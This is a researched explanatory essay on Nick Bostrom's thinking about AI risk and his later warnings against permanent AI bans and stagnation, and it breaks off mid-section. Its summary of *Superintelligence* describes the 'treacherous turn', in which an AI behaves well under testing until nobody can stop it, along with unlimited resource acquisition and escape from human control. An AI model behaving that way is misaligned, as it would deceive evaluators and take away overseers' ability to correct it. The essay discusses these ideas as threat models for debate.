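# Nick Bostrom's shift toward warning against AI overregulation and stagnation

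## Who Nick Bostrom is and the ideas the debate turns on

Nick Bostrom (born 1973) is a Swedish-born philosopher who studies the long-term future of humanity and the technologies that could transform or end it. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to raise public concern about human extinction through artificial intelligence. In late 2023 he also began warning that people might become so afraid of AI that they never build it. In 2024 he published a book about life after AI has solved humanity's practical problems. In his working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he argued that long delays usually do the people now alive more harm than good.

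Readers disagree about why Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, began to warn that humanity might never build AI, and about what changed in his thinking. In *Full speed ahead* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström counts Bostrom among the people who have influenced him most, yet he reads Bostrom's new paper as an argument for accelerationism, the position that AI development should go faster, and calls that position abhorrent. In 2024 Bostrom told the journalist Tom Ough, for *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), that there had been "no fundamental shift in my thinking". He said this two years before the new paper, so it doesn't show whether his thinking changed later.

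### Life and the Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom grew up as Niklas Boström in Helsingborg, on Sweden's southern coast. *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile by Khatchadourian (2015), dates his intellectual ambition to 1989, when he found an anthology of nineteenth-century German philosophy in a library and decided that he had squandered his life so far. He finished school from home, taking the exams in ten weeks. At university he studied philosophy, mathematics, logic and artificial intelligence, and later physics and computational neuroscience.

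In 1996, as a graduate student in London, Bostrom joined an online group of transhumanists, people who want to use technology to extend human life and improve human bodies and minds far beyond their present limits. He soon co-founded a transhumanist association. Daniel Hill, a friend from those years, told Khatchadourian that Bostrom's interest in science grew out of his "understandable desire to live forever, basically". In a 2008 essay written as a message from a future utopia, Bostrom urged readers to turn their "biggest gun on aging".

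Bostrom, who became famous for fearing AI, had therefore wanted very advanced technology from the beginning. According to Ough, he was writing by 2001 that machine intelligence and nanotechnology might interfere with humanity's ascent to a transhuman future. These dangers concerned him partly because they could prevent that future.

In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University with money from James Martin, a technology entrepreneur. The institute brought together philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists to work, without teaching duties, on questions that few academics then took seriously. It contributed a good deal to AI alignment and AI governance, both now established fields.

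The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024. According to its closing statement, the Faculty of Philosophy had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Bostrom told Ough that the university's stated reason was a lack of "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute. Oxford said publicly only that it had made the decision after considering how best to structure its research.

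In January 2023 Bostrom published an email he had sent to a mailing list in 1996, along with an apology. In the email he had asserted that Black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He wrote in 2023 that he completely repudiated it. Oxford suspended him during an investigation, then told him that August that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere. Bostrom says he asked whether the email had played a part in his institute's closure and the university said no. Oxford has not contradicted this account.

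He did not look for another university post. By August 2024, when he appeared on the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *The path to utopia*, he was founder and Director of Research of the Macrostrategy Research Initiative.

### The argument of *Superintelligence*

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a less demanding standard, met by AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. In the 2026 paper, Bostrom does not distinguish sharply between the two because his argument there does not depend on the distinction.

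*Superintelligence* explains why such a system could be hard to control. A system's skill at reaching goals does not determine what those goals are, so a brilliant machine could still pursue something worthless or harmful. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, which gives the machine a reason to acquire them without limit. The first system to pull far ahead of its rivals might also gain enough power to shape the future unchecked. It could destroy humanity without malice, because people are made of useful atoms and depend on land and energy that it could put to other uses. Testing might not reveal the danger, since a system that understood its situation would have reason to behave well until nobody could stop it. Bostrom named this possibility the treacherous turn.

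Each step in this argument is a possibility, and together they do not establish how probable the outcome is. If safe and unsafe systems would both behave well under test, as the idea of the treacherous turn supposes, then good behaviour proves little, and it is hard to say what evidence would ever reassure a worried observer. Some later critics doubt the premise that a single machine would dominate. Seth Baum, who works on catastrophic risk, told Ough that AI now seems to be heading towards multiple systems, though he thought it harsh to call the older forecast a mistake and accepted that the technology might still move back towards it.

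The book became a bestseller. Elon Musk promoted it on Twitter, writing that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and Bill Gates recommended it. Sam Altman, who went on to lead OpenAI, called it the best thing he had seen on the subject. Many AI researchers were unimpressed, and Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex".

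Bostrom compared humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose survival now depends on a cleverer species. He also likened people facing an explosive growth in machine intelligence to small children playing with a bomb. In a passage that Chace quotes in *Book review superintelligence*, he wrote that the sensible thing would be to "put it down gently" and "back out of the room". Given these memorable images and a chapter titled "Is the default outcome doom?", his reputation as a pessimist is unsurprising.

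Bostrom's reputation leaves out what he hoped for. When *Superintelligence* appeared, the Oxford Martin School (2014) quoted him calling superintelligence quite possibly humanity's "most important and most daunting challenge". In the same announcement, the School asked how people might achieve a "controlled detonation", or how to set off superintelligence safely. In the book's last sentence, Bostrom looks forward to "a compassionate and jubilant use of humanity's cosmic endowment", the stars and galaxies that a surviving civilisation could reach.

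### What counts as a catastrophe, and for whom

Alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend. Bostrom's best-known example of failure is a powerful AI whose makers ask it to increase a paperclip factory's output. It keeps improving itself and eventually turns the earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories, which fits its instructions but is not what anybody wanted. Bostrom distinguishes the technical problem of alignment from the problem of governance, which is how to stop people from using well-aligned AI for war or oppression, and how to make sure that developers adopt safety methods once they exist.

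An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The second half covers disasters in which nobody dies. A worldwide dictatorship that no one could overthrow would qualify, even if it fed and housed its subjects well.

Permanent stagnation is another, in which humanity survives but never reaches advanced technology. Today's world might continue for a million years, with the same diseases and lifespans, because some early decision ruled out further progress. Khatchadourian found this possibility among the futures Bostrom was considering in 2015, somewhere between extinction and a flourishing posthuman civilisation, with people "forever mired in the 'human era'". To many people it would not sound like a catastrophe. Whether it is one depends on how much better the alternatives could be, and Bostrom thinks they could be enormously better.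 He told Clearer Thinking that the idea of existential risk contains a value judgement as well as a description, and that millions of years of humans "doing the same old human things" would be something of a letdown.

A pause is a temporary halt to developing or deploying more capable AI. For example, the leading governments might forbid training larger models for two years while researchers test the existing ones. A permanent ban is a legal or social prohibition that is never lifted. The two can look identical at first, and much of the later argument about Bostrom concerns whether a pause could become a permanent ban.

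P(doom) is shorthand for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Some people use it to mean the chance of human extinction, and others the chance of any very bad outcome. In Bostrom's 2026 paper, it means the chance that superintelligence kills everyone if humanity launches it at a given time. That chance can fall as safety research advances.

People who agree on that figure may still disagree about what to do because they differ on whose interests count. The person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who already exist, while the impersonal view also counts those of everyone who might exist in the future.

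Whether to launch superintelligence now can depend on whether we count only existing people or future people too, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that launching today carries a P(doom) of 10 per cent, that fifty years of further research would cut it to 5 per cent, and that a safe superintelligence would end nearly all disease and ageing. Launching today would kill an expected 800 million of the roughly eight billion people alive. Waiting would halve the risk, but about 170,000 people die every day, by the figure Bostrom uses, and at that rate some 3.1 billion would die over the fifty years, most of them people alive now. Anyone who counts only existing people should therefore prefer to launch. The impersonal view, which also counts future people, favours waiting. If humanity's future could hold a trillion people, cutting extinction risk by five percentage points would save an expected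 50 billion lives, far more than would be lost during the wait.

Bostrom knew of this tension long before 2026. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes from an online reading group on his 2014 book, records that the person-affecting perspective "favors speed". In the forum discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he told a critic that he would not argue that this perspective was the correct stance, only that it might form part of a more plausible and complicated one.

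### Two ways to go wrong

Humanity could err by building superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it, or by never building it at all. Bostrom wrote the fable that opens *Superintelligence* to illustrate the first error, but it can also illustrate the second. Some sparrows decide to find an owl's egg and raise the chick to help them build their nests. A one-eyed sparrow named Scronkfinkle objects that they ought to learn how to tame an owl before they bring one home, and the others ignore him. His advice is about the order of these steps. If the flock were frightened enough to ban owl eggs forever, it would be safe from owls but would never have their help with the nests.

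When the book came out, Bostrom himself was giving the same advice as Scronkfinkle. In an interview for Noema's *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, he said that a sane and well-coordinated humanity would "postpone development of superintelligence until we figure out how to do so safely". He still intended for superintelligence to be built once it was safe. The article reports that he thought catastrophe was the more likely outcome as things stood.

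Bostrom argues that never building superintelligence would also be dangerous, because the world is not safe without it. He told Clearer Thinking that AI differs from other existential risks because, if it goes well, it could protect humanity against many of the others, such as engineered diseases. In the 2026 paper he describes the choice as one between different risky paths. He was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two AI researchers who call for a global ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He wrote that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

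Despite their symmetry, the two claims describe different losses. Yudkowsky and Soares mean human extinction, while Bostrom means the ordinary deaths, one by one, of everyone now living, whose children and grandchildren would carry on. The two come close to being the same loss only on the person-affecting view.

A person can consistently fear both errors. *AI Utopia* (Harris, 2024) lists the failure of alignment and the failure to make progress as the "twin concerns" of a conversation with Bostrom. P(doom) measures the danger of building superintelligence, while the chance that nobody ever builds it is a separate quantity, and both can rise at once. For example, a frightening accident at an AI company might lead an observer to think that the technology is more dangerous and that a permanent ban is more likely.

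A new warning about never building AI could therefore have several causes. Bostrom may have lowered his P(doom). He may instead have kept the same estimate but come to think a permanent ban more likely than he did in 2014. He may also have begun to give more weight to people now alive, who bear most of the harm from delay. In 2024 he gave Ough an explanation that doesn't depend on any of these changes. He said that when he wrote *Superintelligence*, the dangers were the urgent subject and a detailed picture of the benefits could wait. This is a good explanation for why he would write a book about utopia, but a weaker one for why he would warn about bans.

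## What Bostrom wrote about speed and delay before 2023

Bostrom listed an end to technological progress among possible catastrophes more than twenty years before he warned that people might never build AI. In his papers of 2002 and 2003, he also argued that superintelligence should arrive early. His later statements therefore look like a sharper turn from his 2014 book than from those papers.

### Halted progress as a catastrophe

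In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom sorted the ways humanity could lose its future into four groups. A bang is a sudden extinction. In a crunch, people live on but never become posthuman, his word for beings with far greater abilities and much longer lives than ours. In a shriek, a posthuman society arises but achieves only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman society arises but slowly loses the things we value.

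Bostrom classed halted progress as a "crunch" and described two main ways it could happen. The first was social. A fundamentalist religious or ecological movement might come to dominate the world and use advanced surveillance or mind control to make its rule permanent, much as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Other kinds of social stagnation could have the same effect, since progress had stood still or gone backwards in many places before. The second was "technological arrest", in which nobody forbids anything but the technical problems prove too hard.

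He thought crunches fairly unlikely. "The probability of a crunch seems much smaller than that of a bang", he wrote, and he advised readers not to let crunches dominate their thinking unless technological and economic development slowed substantially. In the same paper he put the total probability of existential disaster at no less than 25 per cent. He ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth in a rough list of bangs, behind deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in.

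Bostrom was unconcerned about prohibition partly because he did not expect it to work. He wrote that if a technology was feasible and commercially valuable, it was probably impossible to prevent its development in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance. He made a partial exception for technologies that need rare materials or large manufacturing plants. The most capable AI systems of the 2020s depend on large plants that make advanced chips, so by his reasoning a ban on AI is more feasible than a ban on nanotechnology, the technology he mostly had in mind.

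In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom gave stagnation its own category. The four categories were now human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. He also changed the standard from posthumanity to technological maturity, the state in which productivity and control over nature are close to the highest achievable levels. Humanity could permanently fall short of it if civilisation collapsed and never recovered, if it repeatedly collapsed and recovered, or if progress levelled off. A permanent ban on AI would fit most naturally under the last of these. The separate category made stagnation more prominent, but it does not show that Bostrom had come to think stagnation more likely.

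### What a delay costs

*Astronomical Waste* (2003) is the best-known early statement of the case for speed, though it also contains an argument against it. Bostrom began by observing that "suns are illuminating and heating empty rooms". An advanced civilisation could use that energy to support worthwhile lives, so every year that humanity takes to reach the stars means fewer such lives.

To estimate the loss from delay, Bostrom assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. He took from earlier work an estimate that advanced nanotechnology could draw 10⁴² computing operations per second from each star, and he assumed that a human brain performs 10¹⁷ or fewer. Together the stars would supply 10⁵⁵ operations per second, enough to simulate 10³⁸ human minds at once. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay loses 10³⁸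 potential lives, or roughly 10²⁹ per second.

For readers who doubt that a computer simulation could be a person, Bostrom offered a lower figure, based on ten billion biological humans around each star. The supercluster would then hold 10²³ people, and more than ten trillion potential lives would still be lost with each second of delay.

Bostrom concluded from these numbers that reducing existential risk matters far more than speed. The stars will last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last for years or decades. If a civilisation could use these resources at a steady rate for a billion years, starting one year late would lose a billionth of the total. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point would save a hundredth of the total in expectation, as much as a delay of ten million years would lose. Bostrom put the equivalent delay at "over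 10 million years". He told utilitarians who count all possible future people that reducing existential risk should be their first, second, third and fourth priority.

The calculation applies only to temporary delays. According to an online entry on the phrase "astronomical waste", later writers typically use it for the loss humanity would suffer if it never expanded into space, or expanded badly, whereas Bostrom was writing about the loss from expanding late. On the assumptions above, humanity would lose one part in a hundred million of its future to a ten-year pause, but could lose nearly all of it to a permanent ban. A pause that cut the risk of extinction by two percentage points but had a 3 per cent chance of lasting forever would fail Bostrom's test. He did not discuss that case in 2003, but he could later warn about permanent bans without giving up any of the paper's premises.

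### What changes for people already alive

Bostrom then considered the person-affecting view. If nobody alive at the time could survive long enough to enjoy the resources of space, extinction would shorten the lives of the roughly six billion people then living by about forty years on average. He considered this a disaster on a scale similar to world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not automatically outweigh every other cause.

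The answer changes if some people now alive might live to benefit. A breakthrough could halt ageing within their lifetimes, and Bostrom thought it unreasonable to put the chance of this below about 1 per cent, given the poor record of technological forecasting. Those people might then gain billions of subjective years of life with greatly expanded abilities, and even a small chance of that could matter more than the forty ordinary years.

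This argument works only if extra years and resources keep making life better. Bostrom acknowledged that money seems to improve life only up to a point, since Bill Gates does not appear dramatically happier than many people of modest means. But he said future technology might turn resources into longer life and greater mental powers, whose value need not decline in the same way. That is possible, and the case for treating the benefit as astronomical depends on it, but he offered little evidence for it.

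On these assumptions, a person-affecting utilitarian should "emphasize speed of technological development", because existing people must stay alive long enough to benefit, but must also weigh deaths from old age against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone. A utilitarian who counts all future people should choose safety over speed whenever the two conflict. The model in Bostrom's 2026 paper quantifies the person-affecting trade-off.

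Bostrom had raised the same problem a year earlier, in 2002. He wrote that if a good future ought to include as many as possible of the people now alive, even a smooth transition to a posthuman world eighty years later would be a major existential risk, unless medicine extended lives or people widely adopted cryonics (freezing bodies in the hope of later revival). In a footnote he added that on this view the deaths of 150,000 people a day were already part of a potentially existential disaster. He declined to say whether the view was right, calling the question "a profound axiological problem", a problem about what has value. He therefore considered the deaths of people now alive from the start of his thinking about delay, but he had not yet based a policy argument on them.

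### "With great care, as soon as possible"

Bostrom gave more direct advice in a short paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). In its last section, he asked whether people should delay or accelerate the development of superintelligence. He listed possible benefits, including ending disease and poverty and allowing people to live indefinitely. He also described how it could go wrong. Its makers might design it to serve only themselves, or make a mistake about its goals, as in the paperclip example. It might also create a false utopia, a world that looked desirable in advance but had irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing.

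Bostrom concluded by recommending "implementing superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible", though he did not get there by adding up these benefits and harms. He argued that if superintelligence is feasible, somebody will probably build it sooner or later, so humanity will have to take the gamble at some point. A successful superintelligence could then reduce other existential risks, such as the use of advanced nanotechnology in war or terrorism. If nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive it and then face superintelligence too.

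Bostrom recommended both speed and care, and he had just explained how a careless project could end in disaster. But he did not say how much delay developers should accept for a given amount of extra care, which is the choice they face when the two conflict.

The advice is consistent with *Astronomical Waste*, published in the same year, even though that paper puts safety far above speed. Bostrom wanted superintelligence early because he thought its early arrival would make humanity safer overall, and a person who cares only about reducing existential risk could agree.

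### Which technology should come first

The argument about nanotechnology applies a broader principle that Bostrom called differential technological development. It holds that people should try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, for example by developing vaccines before biological weapons. Bostrom doubted that bans would hold, so he thought influencing the order in which technologies arrived was more realistic than stopping any of them.

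In 2002 Bostrom already considered superintelligence especially worth promoting, because it could advise on policy and shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive nanomachines and effective defences. His main exception was that nanotechnology might need to come first if it was important to reach superintelligence by copying human brains into computers, since nanotechnology would make the copying much easier. He set out the general case for putting superintelligence first in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* and returned to it in his November 2023 interview.

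Some hypothetical figures, which are not Bostrom's, illustrate the argument. Suppose that biotechnology and nanotechnology each carry a 10 per cent risk of existential catastrophe, that AI carries a 20 per cent risk, and that they arrive in that order. The chance of surviving all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 64.8 per cent, so the total risk is 35.2 per cent. If AI comes first and then removes the other two dangers, the total risk is 20 per cent.

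| Sequence | Biotechnology risk | Nanotechnology risk | AI risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI last | 10% | 10% | 20% | 35.2% |
| AI first, removing the other risks | 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| AI first, halving the other risks | 5% | 5% | 20% | 27.8% |
| AI first, but hurried | 0% | 0% | 35.2% | 35.2% |
| AI last, after long safety research | 10% | 10% | 1.2% | 20% |

AI can therefore be the most dangerous of the three technologies and still be the best one to build first. The advantage shrinks if AI only partly protects against the others, and it disappears if hurrying raises AI's own risk to 35.2 per cent. Slowing the other two technologies, if anybody can do that, would also achieve the preferred order without hurrying AI.

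The last row shows how far safety research would have to reduce AI's risk for a delay to break even. If the dangerous forms of biotechnology and nanotechnology arrive during the delay, that risk must fall from 20 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. This requirement depends heavily on the risks assumed for the other technologies. If each carried a risk of 1 per cent instead of 10, reducing AI's risk to about 18 per cent would be enough.

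### The case for waiting in *Superintelligence*

By 2014 Bostrom put much more weight on what a delay could achieve. In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, he wrote that the arguments for building superintelligence sooner assume it is equally risky whenever it arrives. He gave "several quite strong reasons" to expect the risk to fall over several decades. Researchers had only recently recognised the problem of controlling a superintelligence, and most of the best ideas about it were less than about ten years old. More time might also bring better international cooperation and sounder public judgement, though he was less sure of these.

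He supported this with a distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk grows with the time spent in a dangerous condition, as the chance of an asteroid strike or a nuclear war adds up over the years. A step risk comes from a particular transition and ends when the transition is over. Crossing a minefield is an example, since running twice as fast does not halve the danger. Bostrom thought superintelligence might be a step risk if it emerged quickly, in which case the danger would depend mainly on how well people had prepared.

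If the world's state risk is low, waiting adds little danger. Bostrom judged it very unlikely that an existential catastrophe would occur within a decade if technology stayed as it was in 2014, while ten more years of preparation might make later steps much safer. Suppose the world without superintelligence has a 0.1 per cent chance of destruction each year. A ten-year wait then adds a risk of about 1 per cent, and is worthwhile if research lowers AI's risk from 20 per cent to below about 19.2 per cent. That target is far easier to meet than the 1.2 per cent in the table, because this example assumes that dangerous new technologies do not arrive during the wait. Much of the disagreement about delay is over whether they would arrive.

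Kenzi Amodei, whose views appear in the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 27*, doubted that the risk of waiting was so low. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but have seen no sign of other civilisations, so at least one step between a lifeless planet and a civilisation that spreads through space must be extremely hard. If that step is still ahead of us, something usually destroys civilisations at about our stage. Amodei argued that it was probably not a runaway superintelligence, because a machine that took over its home planet and spread through space would be as visible as its makers would have been. The danger would then come in the period before AI.

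One participant objected that an AI could destroy its makers and never leave its home planet. Bostrom had also pointed out in 2002 that the hard step might be behind us, for instance in the origin of complex cells. If so, the absence of any sign of alien civilizations would be little evidence about our future. The argument gives some reason to doubt that waiting is safe, but we can't use it to tell how dangerous waiting is.

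Bostrom applied his preference for more time to the computer industry. According to the summary of the chapter in *Superintelligence 27*, he thought faster progress in hardware was probably bad on the impersonal view, because it would bring machine intelligence sooner and let developers rely on brute computing power, with less need to understand what they were building. Between 2003 and 2014 his advice had moved from "as soon as possible" towards delay, and he explained the change by what safety researchers might do with the extra time.

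Even so, in 2014 he regarded the end of technological progress as a real possibility. His "technological completion conjecture" holds that humanity will eventually obtain all important basic capabilities, but only if research and development do not effectively cease. He wrote that nobody could take this condition for granted, especially where existential risk was involved. The passage is not a warning about bans, because research could end through the collapse of civilisation as well as by choice.

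Most of the chapter takes the impersonal view. On the person-affecting view, Bostrom again favoured speed, for much the same reason as in 2003. He added that people now alive have a particular reason to want treatments that would keep them alive until superintelligence arrives.

The *Superintelligence 27* notes broadly agreed, but pointed out that this reason for haste weakens as other prospects improve. A person who expects to die in thirty years may accept a considerable risk for a chance at a much longer life. Once medicine offers a reasonable chance of living for centuries anyway, the same person has far more to lose from a catastrophe and less to gain from hurrying.

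### Too much fear, and too little control

Soon after the success of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom began to worry about how people might react to warnings about AI. He discussed this with Andy Fitch in *Letter from Utopia*, an interview probably from about 2016, since Fitch refers to a book by the economist Robin Hanson from that year as new. Bostrom said he thought *Superintelligence* had achieved one of its aims, which was to draw attention to the danger. In his view, the subject now needed good researchers and people to start thinking about policy, rather than "a higher level of concern".

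He then said the discussion could go wrong if AI developers felt that others had "painted" them "as villains", banded together, and denied that any risk existed to avoid helping "the fear-mongers". Safety researchers would then have nobody to talk to in the laboratories where their work mattered most. He told Fitch that this had not happened but that preventing it remained a priority.

This is an early sign that Bostrom thought too much alarm could do harm. He was concerned that frightened or insulted developers would build AI less safely. He did not suggest in this exchange that public fear might stop them from building it at all.

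Bostrom's next major paper on technological risk, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), called for more control. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. For example, if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials, a few malicious people could ruin the world. He argued that a civilisation facing such a discovery might need far more effective policing, including extensive surveillance, and much stronger global governance.

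Halting all technological development would also prevent the invention of a "black ball" technology, but Bostrom rejected this option. He thought that a general halt would be extremely difficult to achieve and that, if it lasted, the loss would be great enough to count as an existential catastrophe in itself. He still recommended holding back particular dangerous technologies. Four years before the 2023 interview, he was willing to consider drastic restrictions on what people could do with technology, but not a permanent end to its development.

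## The November 2023 interview: a new worry about stopping too much

During 2023, fear of AI spread from specialists to the public and governments. By November, Bostrom thought this fear might one day lead to a permanent ban on advanced AI.

### A year of alarm

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model, on 14 March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a Future of Life Institute open letter dated eight days later, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. The letter cited *Superintelligence* among the works that showed the danger. By 5 May, 27,565 people had signed it.

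The signers wrote that they did not want "a pause on AI development in general", only a step back from the race to build ever-larger models. Other people soon blurred the difference between a pause and a ban. Fortune (2023) used "ban" in its headline about the letter. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Time* that six months was far too little and that AI scaling had to stop entirely until researchers solved alignment, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*. The signers themselves gave human cloning as an example of a technology on which society had "hit pause", although laws against cloning people usually have no end date.

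On 30 May several hundred scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The center also cited a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October, and the British government held an international summit on AI safety in the first days of November. The Daily Beast credited Bostrom's ideas with influencing both.

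### An interview mostly about danger

Florence Read (2023) interviewed Bostrom for UnHerd, a British online magazine, which published the video on 10 November. UnHerd also published an edited text, which The Browser's *Nick Things* dates to 12 November. The two versions differ in ways that affect what Bostrom seems to have meant, and some of his best-known remarks are only in the video. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the closing part of the video at length in *Bostrom Goes Unheard* (2023), using a transcript that Jordan Chase-Young had posted on Twitter.

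Mowshowitz estimated that Bostrom spent the first 80 per cent of the interview on existential risk. Bostrom began by stressing that a catastrophe is existential only if it lasts indefinitely, and gave the example of a surveillance dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow.

He then explained how AI could help create such a dictatorship. Governments have been able to collect phone calls and messages for decades, but they needed a human analyst to read any one person's emails. AI could analyse everybody's political opinions at once and write different propaganda for each citizen. If a government also fed in data from facial recognition and credit cards, it could get a good idea of what each person was doing and thinking. A sufficiently powerful regime might use this knowledge to make itself "immune to overthrow".

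On alignment, Bostrom told Read that a method for steering AI would have to keep working after the system became cleverer than its builders and they could no longer understand what it was doing. He said they might have to get it right on the first try. He saw no clear barrier to AI escaping human control within a year or two, though he did not think this the most likely outcome. Just before he warned about overreaction, he said he hoped companies would test new systems before release, to check that nobody could use them to make biological weapons or commit cybercrime. He noted that OpenAI had held GPT-4 for about half a year and tested it before releasing it.

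### The chance of never building it

When Read asked about the benefits, Bostrom called them "enormous". He said it would be "tragic" if humanity never developed advanced AI, because all the paths to really great futures lead through superintelligence. He immediately added that the transition would carry major risks and that people needed to be very careful.

None of this was new, but Bostrom now thought it more likely that nobody would ever build superintelligence. Over "the last year or so", he had begun "slightly worrying" that people might overshoot the useful level of concern. It still seemed unlikely to him that the world would end up in a "permafrost", where nobody ever develops AI, but "less unlikely than it did a year ago".

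Bostrom gave no figure for this probability or for what it had been a year earlier. His words would fit a rise from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, or from 10 to 20 per cent. *Astronomical Waste* implies that even the smaller rise could matter more than millions of years of delay, if a permanent ban would lose as much of the future as extinction. He didn't make this comparison in the interview with Read, but it shows how he could reasonably worry about something he thought unlikely. By the same reasoning, hurrying AI to avoid a one-point risk of a ban would be a mistake if it added more than one point to P(doom).

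His phrase "the last year or so" suggests that the worry began around the end of 2022 or early 2023. He did not mention it in an April interview with The New York Times, *What if A.I. Sentience Is a Question of Degree?* (2023). When the interviewer brought up the pause letter and asked how credible the existential threat was, Bostrom replied that he had long expected the transition to superintelligence to carry existential risks. He said this "hasn't changed", though he now expected the transition sooner. He said people should have spent the past three decades in training for the challenge, but had instead been "lying on the couch eating popcorn". He did not say whether he supported the letter.

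This is weak evidence that the worry came later. The interview was short and mostly about whether AI systems could be sentient, and nobody asked him whether people might become too afraid. Still, a question about a letter calling for a moratorium gave him an obvious chance to raise the subject.

### From fear to a permanent ban

Bostrom's explanation of how a ban might come about starts with his claim that people "like to move in herds". He feared a "big stampede" to say negative things about AI, which could stigmatise the subject so much that nobody could say anything good about it. In the video he also compared public alarm to "a big wrecking ball", which people cannot control precisely once it is moving.

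Bostrom suggested in the video that AI tools for surveillance, propaganda and censorship could lock in whatever orthodoxy prevailed five or ten years later, so that humanity would "never take this next step". This would explain why a ban would be permanent, which stigma alone does not, since opinion could change back. Earlier in the interview he had described a dictatorship using the same tools to protect itself. In this scenario, a society would use them to preserve its hostility to superintelligence, and would rely on weaker AI to enforce a ban on stronger AI.

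In 2002, Bostrom doubted that a ban could hold in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance. Better surveillance would partly answer that doubt, but every country able to build superintelligence would still have to join the ban, or one power would have to force it on the rest. He did not tell Read how either might happen.

UnHerd cut the lock-in step from the edited text, along with several other remarks.

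| Subject | Transcript of the video | Edited text |
|---|---|---|
| Why a ban would last | AI tools lock in the prevailing opinion | No explanation |
| How close a ban is | A few more years like the last one would bring a permanent ban | There "may pretty much be a permanent ban" |
| How fear spreads | Herds, a stampede and a "wrecking ball" | Herds and a stampede |
| Right level of concern | Slightly higher than in 2023 | Slightly higher than in 2023 |
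| Regret about focusing on risk | The question, "Yeah" and a reason | Neither question nor answer |

The second row shows how much the editing could alter an argument. In the video, Bostrom asked Read to imagine plotting how the attitudes of the public and policymakers had changed over the past year. If they changed as much in each of the next three years, he said, "we'll pretty much be there". The edited text keeps the result but drops the condition, so he seems to raise the possibility of a ban without giving a reason.

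The reason he gave is not strong. One year is very little evidence for a trend, and 2023 was unusual because many people formed an opinion about AI for the first time, which they could not do again in 2024. Concern about extinction is also very different from support for a permanent ban. The company heads who signed the May statement, for example, kept building more capable models.

Bostrom thought attitudes had changed mainly because people had seen for themselves how much each version of GPT improved on the last. If so, further technical progress could keep raising public concern, which supports his extrapolation. But better models also give more people a reason to want AI. Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, reported in September that companies and consumers had adopted the technology faster in the six months since the letter, so use was rising along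 with concern. The three years in Bostrom's example have now passed without a permanent ban. This doesn't refute his claim, which was conditional, but it suggests that the pace of change in 2023 was a poor guide to the years that followed.

### Dying of something else first

Bostrom also worried that even during a temporary ban, humanity might go extinct in some other way, perhaps through synthetic biology, "without even ever getting" to "roll the die" with AI. He imagined people concluding that they should wait a thousand years, and thought civilisation was unlikely to stay on track for that long. He repeated his older argument that AI should arrive before any revolution in biotechnology.

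Bostrom's claim about a thousand years holds even if the annual risk is small. If civilisation has a 0.07 per cent chance of going permanently off track each year, it has about an even chance of lasting a thousand years, and any higher risk makes survival less likely than not. Over ten years, the same risk is only about 0.7 per cent. Someone could therefore agree with Bostrom about a thousand-year wait and still favour a ten-year pause that cut the danger from AI by one percentage point.

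A short pause becomes hard to defend on these grounds only if the annual risk is much higher, or if the pause is likely to turn into a very long one. Bostrom did not argue in the interview that either condition held. He used the thousand-year wait as an example of overshooting and did not say how long a reasonable delay would be, though he did say that humanity needed some time to prepare for AI.

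### How much concern he wanted

In November 2023 Bostrom still thought people were not worried enough. "It's more dangerous than most people have realised", he told Read. He thought the best level of concern was slightly higher than it was then, and wanted concern to rise to that point and stop. Read called this a "Goldilocks level of fear".

This advice is hard to reconcile with his image of the wrecking ball. If nobody can control public alarm precisely, nobody can raise it slightly and then hold it there. The two could be consistent if concern was already rising by itself, since someone who wanted a little more of it could then reasonably stop pushing. Mowshowitz assumed that this was Bostrom's view, and it fits what Bostrom said next about his own work.

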